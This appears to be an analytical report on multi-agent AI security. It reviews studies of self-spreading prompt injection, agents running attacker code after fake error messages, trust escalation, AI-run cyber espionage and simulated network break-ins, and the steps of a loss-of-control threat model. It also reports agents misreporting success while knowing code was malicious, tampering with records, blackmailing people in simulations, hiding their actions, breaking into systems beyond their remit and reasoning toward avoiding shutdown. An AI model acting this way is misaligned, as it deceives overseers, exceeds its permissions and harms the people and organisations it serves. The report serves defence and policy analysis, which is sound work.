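If each agent has five contacts and the success rate is 40%, as for Kimi-K2.5, people would have to clean up more than two thirds of the infected agents in every round to stop the infection from growing. If they cleaned up only 5%, the success rate would have to be below about 1%. The model assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts and that the laboratory rates apply everywhere, so its threshold is more useful than its forecast.

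OpenClaw's own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can change, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

### Do models accept from agents what they refuse from users?

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) manipulated the flow of work between agents in three popular frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A user asked a team of agents to look at a web page or file that contained a fake error message. The agent that opened it reported the error to the others, and the team sometimes responded by running the attacker's code.

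When a user asked directly for such code, teams using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. In the web version of the attack, these teams ran it 58–90% of the time, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Ordinary prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. The paper also gives averages of 45–64% across models, but these are less reliable because one of them is 58%, even though all the rates behind it are between 60% and 100%.

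GPT-4o doesn't necessarily trust agents more than users, because the user openly asked for something dangerous, whereas the team of agents was responding to what looked like an error. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which had the code run. The attack succeeded in those runs partly because the coding agent didn't tell the orchestrator that the code was malicious.

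Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared three ways of getting a model to install malware:

| Source of the malicious instruction | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 |
| A hidden line in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent that had read such a document | 18 of 18 |

A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 attempts, so the last row doesn't mean the attack always worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the hidden line but ran the command when another agent sent it.

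Even this comparison changed more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and it got the command without the manipulative language around it. It may have obeyed because of its role, or because the message looked less suspicious. A cleaner test would change only the sender and keep the job and wording the same.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to such a test by giving agents requests that claimed authority the user had not granted. Averaged over 16 models, agents acted on these requests at similar rates regardless of which sender the request named. Claimed rank may matter more. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents with lower status were more likely to answer an unsafe question when the other agent had higher status. That experiment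 measured only what the agents wrote, not whether they would take a harmful action.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Agent compromise has the most evidence from real systems. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a report that found 506 prompt-injection attacks on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents read each other's posts. The malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace were also real attacks. Neither finding shows how many agents followed the attackers' instructions, and no attacker is known to have released anything like Zhang and colleagues' self-spreading attack.

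The evidence for flow manipulation comes from laboratory tests, such as those by Triedman and colleagues. Bryan and colleagues give only scenarios for agent injection, impersonation, provisioning poisoning and multi-agent jailbreaks. The evidence for inter-agent trust escalation is stronger than a scenario but weaker than a laboratory test. It is one of Microsoft's 2026 additions, which Microsoft says it chose because a year of testing deployed systems gave it compelling reasons to include them. Those were authorised tests, not real attacks, and Microsoft gives no success rate for trust escalation.

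### Proving who sent a message

Microsoft recommends that every message between agents carry proof of the sender's identity, at least where the risks are high. Digital signatures can provide this proof. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, and other agents' software verifies them with a matching public key. If anyone changes a signed message, the signature no longer matches. Signatures therefore also protect against what *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) calls an agent-in-the-middle attack, in which someone alters messages in transit without compromising any agent.

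The payment software could then reject any approval that lacks the real checker's signature, because a false checker could copy the real one's name but not the key it signs with.

Labelling messages alone is a much weaker defence, because its effect depends on how the model interprets the label. When Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, the attacks' success rate fell by only 5%. Labels worked much better when combined with other defences. One combination, which also marked agents' text with a special symbol, stopped every attack in their test, but Lee and Tiwari didn't use automated methods to search for attacks that could get past it.

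In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested signatures on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack on three older models and reported the highest success rate for each. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time without signatures and 2.8% with them. Signatures made no difference to attacks through documents and other tool outputs, which still succeeded 43% of the time.

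The 2.8% average seems too low. Paul and Nandy say signatures stop three of their four message attacks. The fourth floods an agent with so much text that it loses track of its original instructions, and it succeeded 28% of the time. Even if the other three never worked, the average would be 7%. Signatures may also fail to stop one of those three, in which a compromised agent puts malicious instructions in its own output, because the agent could presumably sign them with its own key.

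Signatures also depend on how agents get their keys. If an attacker has poisoned the process that creates agents, a malicious agent may receive a genuine key.

### Permissions that do not grow

When an agent delegates a task, it should be able to pass on some or all of the user's permissions, but never more. Suppose a clerk can pay listed suppliers up to £1,000 and asks the team to pay a £400 invoice. The orchestrator gives the payer permission for that one payment. If a compromised reader then claims that the finance director has approved £40,000, the bank's software checks the permission instead of the claim and rejects the payment.

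Restricting an agent's tools works only if the limit is enforced outside the model. In Paul and Nandy's tests, giving each agent only the tools its role required stopped every attempt to gain extra privileges. It did not make attacks through messages less successful, because an agent could still mislead another without exceeding its role.

The tools also have to be narrow. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The attack through another agent failed because the receiving agent took only the network address from the message, but the other two attacks still worked. With a more flexible tool for searching files, the attack through another agent succeeded on all three models.

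### Checks that do not rely on another agent's word

A checker is more useful if it looks at the original order and the register of bank details itself instead of relying on the reader's summary.

A false verdict can sway an agent even when the agent has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested agents that used tools to judge other agents' work. Before each judge started, it saw a false verdict that appeared to come from an authority. Seeing it overturned correct verdicts for every judge and dataset in the study. The judges often collected the right evidence but then interpreted it to fit the verdict they had seen. Warnings and other simple remedies reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

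The effect was stronger when the false verdict was that the work had failed. If this carries over to payments, an attacker might find it easier to block a genuine invoice than to get a false one approved. Hiding earlier verdicts from the checker, as with a panel of checkers, would reduce both risks.

Ordinary software can also enforce the order of work. Bryan and colleagues recommend controls that guarantee security checks run regardless of what the agents write. The software could, for instance, accept a stop command only through a separate channel, so that a keyword in an agent's text would not stop the work.

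### When the sender is genuine

A verified agent can still pass on a false or injected message. If a hidden instruction compromises a checking agent, that agent signs the approval the attacker wants with its own key. The signature proves only that the approval came from that agent.

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, separates the sender's identity from the evidence for its claims and from the user's permission for the action. For example, an agent might prove that it belongs to a registered research service and then claim that its registration entitles it to approve publication.

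Boots tested this distinction in 1,260 runs with a small model, Qwen3-4B, which prepared briefings with another agent's help. In one comparison, the model had agreed to help with a limited task, and the other agent later asked for something the user hadn't authorised. The model tried to do it 43.3% of the time. When the other agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to continue, the rate rose to 96.7%, although the model still judged the evidence correctly. These rates may not apply to larger models. Software that checks the user's permission can block such an action however persuasive the other agent is.

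Permission checks help less when each request is acceptable by itself. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked about a professor's availability on a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's calendar. Even attempts that failed to produce a correct calendar leaked the information.

Detecting such an attack requires looking at several conversations together. Paul and Nandy's system included a monitor that checked messages between agents for unusual patterns, and it caught 84% of attempts to spread an attack through the orchestrator. But asking whether a professor is free on Tuesday isn't unusual, so the monitor would also need to link that question to other agents' questions about the rest of the week.

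## Which of these failures could lead to catastrophe?

A wrong payment or a deleted database usually hurts one company. A catastrophe would harm very many people and be hard to reverse. This could happen if people use AI to attack others, if agents escape the control of the people who run them, or if failures spread through many connected agents faster than anyone can stop them.

Misuse doesn't require an agent, because a person can act on a chatbot's advice, but an agent can do much more of the work. Loss of control requires a system that acts over time, and a cascade requires many systems that affect each other.

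### When the attacker owns the agent

Microsoft's list has no separate entry for an agent that works as intended but whose owner uses it to attack others. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

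The group ran Claude Code as a team of agents led by an orchestrator, which split each intrusion into small technical tasks. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

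Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but the attackers told it they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

The attackers also had to deal with Claude's hallucinations. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

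Other experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had played down the human role. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to scare governments into regulating open-source models out of existence.

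Anthropic's report names no victims, includes no technical traces that outsiders could check, and doesn't explain how the company calculated that agents did 80–90% of the work. Even if the figure is right, the agents may have made a smaller share of the important decisions. A person who spends ten minutes choosing the right target may contribute more to an attack than an agent that spends four hours scanning it. But these doubts are only about how much the agents did alone. An attacker who needs ten minutes per target instead of several hours can still attack many more targets.

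### Attacks since then

By November 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system. With ARTEX, a free framework published in July, a user sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists groups that have used it to speed up their existing methods, including Salt Typhoon, which is known for spying on telecommunications companies.

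Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes one attack that went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In another, an agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to stealing data in five minutes. The ARTEX framework uses no new techniques, and its bursts of rapid activity are easy to spot in logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found the same weakness in similar frameworks but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

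AI-assisted attacks have also disrupted governments. *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Canada shut down its system for issuing export permits after a breach, and that another attack forced some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Commission also took services offline but found no evidence of a data breach. Canada restored its system within days, and its government mentions only "AI-enabled tools", which could mean agents or something simpler.

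### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures what agents can do without human help by letting them attack simulated networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a network called The Last Ones, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

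Both networks were weakly defended, and AISI had planted weaknesses in them. It then built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Published | Model | Network | Successful runs |
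|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
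| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. If 1% of them (an invented figure) worked against real companies, an attacker would break into ten networks without hiring a skilled hacker for each one.

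The real rate could be very different. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and no security team was watching the network. It had also disabled one Windows protection for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The agents also had a narrow goal, which was to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

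The NCSC says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. It also says it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

Safeguards on commercial models protect only temporarily if attackers can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the best models in cyber abilities. The gap had been six to ten months for models released earlier in 2025. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

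### Why biology is different

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out every step. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and do delicate laboratory work.

AISI reports that the best models far outscore experts with PhDs on written biology questions, but cautions that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as an expert in a laboratory. In a randomised trial of 153 novices published in 2026, some had help from AI models released by mid-2025. The models provided no significant gain on the trial's main measure.

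A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. The trial also tested advice, while people did the practical work. An agent that could order supplies or control laboratory robots would remove some of the steps where a novice fails, but the trial didn't measure how many. Its result is therefore weak evidence against future biological misuse by agents. The results of Zero Energy are evidence for such misuse, but they are also weak.

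### Do models refuse less when they act?

A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime might still help commit one if the request is presented as an ordinary task with tools. AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, gave agents 110 malicious tasks that required several tool calls. Leading models often complied even without a jailbreak.

A high rate of compliance doesn't prove that tools cause the problem, because the same model might also comply in a chat. To find out, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only the form of the answer. Jaipersaud and Creager came close to this, and the model they tested chose harm more often when it had to call a tool than when it could write freely. Anthropic's chat-based safety training also carried over poorly to agents, which suggests a gap between safety in chat and safety in agent use.

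Newer results suggest that whether an agent complies depends heavily on the model. In Lynch and colleagues' fraud scenario, one model always tampered with the company's records and another never did, although both had the same tools. Acting as an agent therefore doesn't always make a model comply. However, the experiment had no chat version, so it can't show whether either model would have refused more firmly in conversation.

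Agents also give an attacker more ways to hide the purpose of a request. GTG-1002 could ask for its espionage campaign in parts. Suppose a model refuses 99% of openly malicious requests but only 1% of innocent-looking technical ones. If an attacker can divide a crime into 20 such technical tasks, there is an 82% chance that the model refuses none of them (0.99^20), assuming refusals are independent. As with session context contamination, a developer has to look at the whole sequence to stop the attack.

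### The argument for loss of control

Loss of control means that an agent keeps acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't stop it. In the usual argument, an agent acquires a goal that conflicts with what people want, gains enough access to pursue that goal, finds a way to keep running, and then resists attempts to correct it or switch it off.

The last two steps could follow from the first. An agent can't achieve most goals if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to avoid both, even if nobody trained it to value its own survival. This reasoning is strongest for an agent with a lasting, open-ended goal. A payment agent whose only goal is to finish today's invoices has little reason to avoid being switched off tomorrow.

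| Step | Closest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A conflicting goal | Agents sabotaged experiments and blackmailed people in simulations | Whether such a goal would last from one task to the next |
| Access | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Whether agents could keep their access once people tried to remove them |
| Persistence | Models have passed laboratory tests of some skills needed to copy themselves | Whether a copy could survive outside the laboratory |
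| Resistance to correction | Agents hid what they had done and tested ways to falsify records | Whether they could defeat a determined attempt to switch them off |

The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(loss of control) = P(goal) × P(access, given the goal) × P(persistence, given both) × P(resistance, given all three)

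An agent skilled enough to break into protected systems is probably also better at hiding and copying itself, so success at one step makes the later steps more likely. If each of the four steps had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all four happening would be one in 10,000. If the first step had a 10% chance and each later step had a 50% chance given that the earlier ones had happened, the total would be 1.25%, or 125 times higher. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

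Evidence for one step isn't necessarily evidence for another. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to learn how a test scored them, a much narrower goal than surviving indefinitely. They also ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. But an agent with a narrow goal can still cause great harm if it has enough access and people notice too late.

### Could an agent copy itself?

An agent that ran only on its developer's computers would stop if the developer switched them off. To keep running, it would have to copy its model's weights, the very large files of numbers that determine how the model behaves. It would then need another computer powerful enough to run them, a way to pay for it, and software to keep the copy working.

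RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, measures these skills separately. The best models at the time could start programs on rented cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many providers require and to set up copies that would keep running. Models have since become much better at breaking into networks, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

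Even if a model passed the separate tests, it might not be able to complete all the steps in order, because a real attempt could fail at any of them. A developer may guard its weights with far stronger security than the tests include, and a cloud provider may close an account after noticing a stolen credit card or an unusually large bill. A copy also has to avoid detection for as long as it runs. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without an internet connection, so they don't show whether an agent could use a break-in to set up a working copy elsewhere.

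An agent based on an open-weight model wouldn't face the first obstacle, because the weights are already public and it wouldn't have to steal them. It would still need computing power, but a person could deliberately provide that. This would start as misuse and become loss of control once the person could no longer stop the agent.

Copying instructions between agents is much easier than copying a model. Zhang and colleagues' self-spreading attack moved between OpenClaw agents without copying a model, because each agent already had one. But each affected agent's owner could stop the attack on their own machine by shutting down the agent and deleting its altered configuration. A model that had obtained its own computer would have no owner who could shut it down this way.

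### Cascades and the comparison with financial crashes

A cascade can happen even if no agent is especially capable and nobody intends harm. Many small errors could add up to a crisis if they spread between agents that control payments, electricity or hospital supplies.

People often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a comparison. American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to each other's orders, and then recovered most of the loss. A five-second pause in trading on one futures market helped to stop the fall.

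The crash shows that automated systems can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but not how likely AI agents are to do the same. The trading programs operated in a few markets and reacted to the same prices within fractions of a second. Agents at different companies mostly do different work and may never affect each other, which makes a cascade less likely. But if one did begin, there might be no central exchange that could pause all the agents.

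Direct evidence about agents comes from much smaller systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company, Zhang and colleagues' attack spread only on an isolated network, and the experiments on errors in teams typically involve only a few agents. These results support the claim that harmful behaviour can spread between agents, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would spread across an economy.

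Agents can also fail together without communicating. Suppose 10,000 companies each use a payment agent, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and other companies can help the ones affected. Now suppose all the agents use the same model, and a certain kind of message makes them all fail. If such a message reaches them all on 0.1% of days, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 10,000 agents fail on the same day.

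A company that tests only its own agent can't detect this danger, because the agent fails at the same rate in both cases. Using several different models would help with shared flaws, but not if they all follow the same misleading message. Limiting how much an agent can do before a person reviews its work would help with both kinds of failure, for the same reason that a pause helped the futures market.

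### Would non-agentic AI be safer?

If loss of control requires a system that acts on goals over time, one response is to avoid building such systems. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, would try to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it to do research, and it could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Software would block the action if

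P(harm, given the action and the situation) > the acceptable limit

Unlike another agent asked for approval, the guardrail would have no stake in the outcome, but it could still be wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and the guardrail catches 99% of dangerous actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would nearly always stop the dangerous action, along with about 100 harmless ones. If people got into the habit of overriding it, they could end up approving everything, as a tired clerk might.

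One objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. A program could run the predictor in the same kind of loop that turns a language model into an agent, using it at each step to choose the action most likely to achieve a goal. A more accurate predictor might make a better agent.

The proposal still has some use despite this objection. A laboratory that ran such a system only to answer questions would avoid giving it tools and a lasting goal, and would have to add them deliberately. Non-agentic AI therefore does more to prevent accidents than misuse. It can't stop a competitor or a criminal from adding the loop, and companies have a strong commercial reason to add it because customers want agents that finish the work. A chatbot-like system can also influence events if software acts on its answers automatically, as in Lynch and colleagues' experiment on labelling training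 records.

### Can ordinary safeguards contain the danger?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will soon escape human control. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods safely. They would rely on familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions, and on making society more resilient. They also argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on how somebody will use the answer, which the model has no information about, so defenders should concentrate on the later stages of an attack.

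GTG-1002's small, innocent-looking tasks fit this last argument well, and so does the NCSC's response to Zero Energy. The agency advises fixing known weaknesses within hours, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and watching networks continuously. It says none of this is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

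The difficulty is making these changes quickly enough. Most organisations have had years to make them and haven't, while the best models are now only months ahead of those that anyone can download. Slow adoption by careful companies doesn't slow down attackers, who can start using a tool such as ARTEX within weeks and don't have to worry about whether it is safe. OpenClaw's users installed it in large numbers before anyone had secured it.

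The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, takes a position between the two. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including working autonomously. It appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and any model had solved AISI's simulated networks. Those results strengthen the evidence that agents can gain access to systems they shouldn't reach. They are much weaker evidence of whether an agent could keep that access, or keep running, while people were trying to stop it.

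## Are the novel failures really new, and does the label matter?

The NCSC responded to AI-run attacks with advice that security teams have known for years, and some governments think the failures of AI agents are familiar too. Microsoft calls certain failures unique to agents, while Singapore's official framework describes the risks of agents as familiar ones from new sources. Both can be right because they compare agents with different earlier systems.

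### Three official positions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for companies that want to use agents. The first version, from January, says that an agent's new components create new sources of risk, but "the risks themselves are familiar". This is because agents are software built on language models, so they inherit the flaws of ordinary software as well as hallucination, bias and prompt injection from the models.

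The framework isn't entirely consistent. Its summary warns of "new risks", and a footnote cites the World Economic Forum's view that misaligned interactions between agents are a new class of failure.

Version 1.5 followed in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It keeps the sentence about familiar risks but adds a section on systems with several agents. IMDA says the extent to which these systems introduce "qualitatively different risks" is "still being studied". Its possible examples include behaviour that nobody could predict by testing each agent individually, and agent sprawl, in which a company creates more agents than it can keep track of.

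IMDA is therefore confident about single agents but undecided about teams of agents. Its position is closer to Microsoft's than it first appears, because seven of the ten novel failures Microsoft originally listed require more than one agent.

In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public about the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

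Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the same responses for the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank. These included substantive comments from more than 80 organisations and individuals. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a separate one for agents. To justify treating agents as a different category, respondents typically cited their combination of unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory, and many actions in a row at machine speed. Most of these features exist elsewhere. For example, a payroll program has delegated authority, and a chatbot reasons unpredictably.

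In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance separates "new systemic risks", such as failures that cascade from one component to the next, from weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. It still tells organisations to manage both within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems".

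The agencies see agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, but their advice is still strict. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the payment assistant.

### New compared with what?

Let A be the set of failures that agents can have and B the set of failures already known in the baseline systems. The new failures are then

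New = A \ B

which means everything in A that isn't in B. A wider baseline can only shorten this list, so people who agree about every fact can still disagree about how much is new.

| Baseline | Who uses it | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic generative AI, such as chatbots | Microsoft, in its definition of "novel" | One agent impersonating another |
| Traditional software | CAISI, in its main question about threats | Indirect prompt injection, although chatbots already had it |
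| A single agent | CAISI, in its question about multi-agent systems | Failures that need a second agent |
| Traditional software and language models together | IMDA | Possibly some risks of multi-agent systems |

CAISI's wording probably contributed to the agreement that Riggs and colleagues report. CAISI asked for "unique" threats, "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", and said it wasn't seeking information about ordinary chatbots. Anyone who followed these instructions would list indirect prompt injection as a novel threat, even though Bing Chat had the same weakness in 2023, so we can't tell from the responses whether Microsoft is right that some failures are new compared with chatbots.

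The respondents also weren't a random sample of experts. Many sell security products, and some proposed their own approach as a standard. For instance, Okta and Twilio, which sell identity services, want agents to have digital identities. They may well be right, but agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from companies that would benefit from new requirements.

IMDA uses the widest baseline, but listing software failures and model failures separately might miss failures that need both. For example, the malicious instruction in the currency converter's description can change a payment only if a system has a model to read it and a tool to act with. Ordinary software would ignore the description, and a plain chatbot would have no converter. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* also focuses on the distinct risks that arise when developers combine a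 model's outputs with the functions of software.

IMDA could reply that an unauthorised payment is a familiar problem, whatever causes it. Its framework sorts risks by outcome, into erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Microsoft sorts failures by how they happen. When an old harm happens in a new way, IMDA can call the risk familiar and Microsoft can call the failure novel without contradicting each other.

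Almost anything has a precedent if the comparison is loose enough. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), an American think tank, told CAISI that prompt injection is a new method with old principles. It traces those principles to "reflexive control", a Soviet technique of feeding an opponent information that leads them to make the decision you want. The comparison conveys the danger, but a precedent is more useful if its remedy still works, and this one doesn't help a programmer stop the attack.

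### Three precedents in computer security

Microsoft compares inter-agent trust escalation to a flaw called the confused deputy. In the classic case, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988, many customers shared a computer that ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, which also held the billing file. Customers did not, but they could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

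The six agencies describe an agent with the same flaw. A company lets the agent manage purchases and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and then gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do, so nobody notices for some time.

Natural language makes the deputy easier to confuse. Hardy's customer could manipulate only a file name, and a programmer could add a check for that. Any sentence an agent reads might mislead it, and no programmer can list all the dangerous ones. But the classic remedy of attaching permissions to each request instead of to the program still works. A request that carries only a customer's rights can't change the billing file, whatever the text says.

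The second precedent comes from computer networks with no central owner. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one attacker joins such a network under many identities and gains more influence than a single member should have. He argued that a network can't realistically prevent this unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. An attacker who adds ten agents to a team that votes on suppliers is carrying out a Sybil attack.

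A fake computer in a file-sharing network mostly just inflates the number of participants, but a fake agent can also argue. Ten fake agents could each give a different reason for accepting the supplier, which would make them look independent and might persuade the honest agents to change their votes. A list of authorised voters would remove the ten false votes, but the fake agents could still influence the voters unless the software also stopped unlisted agents from messaging them.

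The third precedent is about components that lie. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked in 1982 how a group can reach agreement if some members send false or contradictory messages. They imagined Byzantine generals who have to coordinate an attack by messenger, although some of them are traitors. They proved that, without signed messages, n generals can be sure of agreeing despite m traitors only if

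n ≥ 3m + 1

A team of three therefore can't tolerate even one traitor. Suppose a compromised reader tells the checker that an invoice is for £400 and tells the payer that it is for £4,000. The checker reports £400 to the payer, which then has two figures and can't tell whether the reader or the checker is lying. If agents sign their messages, the checker can forward the reader's original. The payer then has two contradictory messages signed by the reader, so it knows which agent to distrust.

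This mathematics assumes a limit on the number of traitors. Ten generals can cope with three, for example. But an honest agent can become a traitor by reading the wrong message, so the number may grow as the team works. The generals also exchange simple orders that are easy to compare, whereas two honest agents may describe the same invoice in different words. Software can't easily tell a paraphrase from a contradiction unless the agents fill in fixed fields.

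Signatures, membership lists and limited permissions still work because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting any text. The older theories help less where they rely on an honest component staying honest whatever it reads.

The closest precedent for attacks through an agent's screen is the deception of people. Microsoft says that these attacks have no analogue in earlier work on AI security, but that they expose models to tricks previously aimed at humans, such as misleading buttons. Text too small for a person to read is different, because it works on agents but not on people.

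### A removal test

Another way to judge whether a failure is new is to ask whether it could still happen without the agent's tools, without its memory, or without the other agents. If it could still happen with all three removed, it can also occur in a plain chatbot.

The table applies this test to eight of Microsoft's failure modes, including some doubtful cases.

| Failure mode | Microsoft's class | What has to go to end it | What can still happen in a plain chatbot |
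|---|---|---|---|
| Agent impersonation | Novel | The other agents | Nothing, since there is no agent to impersonate |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Novel | Tools, and any other text from outside suppliers | A prompt template from a stranger can skew the answers |
| Harms of allocation | Novel | No single part | A draft schedule can favour the same people |
| Memory poisoning | Existing | Memory | Nothing that lasts beyond the conversation |
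| Loss of data provenance | Existing | Every automatic handoff of data | Little, since a person moves the data |
| Bypass of human approval | Existing | Tools | Nothing, since there is no action to approve |
| Indirect prompt injection | Existing | No single part | A hidden line in a pasted document can change the answer |
| Hallucination | Existing | No single part | The model can state a falsehood |

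The test's results match Microsoft's classification for impersonation, injection and hallucination. They match only partly for supply chain compromise, because Microsoft also counts prompt templates (ready-made instructions) among the components at risk, and a chatbot user can download those too.

Microsoft's "novel" label for allocation harm looks wrong. A manager could ask a chatbot to draft a meeting schedule for a worldwide team, and the draft could give the Americans the best hours. An agent differs mainly in that it sends the invitations itself. The chatbot also has to decide whose needs come first, even though it talks only to the manager. This weakens the argument that the harm is novel because an agent often serves several people with competing needs, while a chatbot usually talks to one. The failure resembles bias amplification, which Microsoft lists as an existing failure.

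Microsoft classifies memory poisoning as an existing failure, although a chatbot without memory can't have it. The label is correct if the baseline includes chatbots that remember their users. As more chatbots gain memory and tools, more of the failures on Microsoft's list will count as existing, even if agents don't change.

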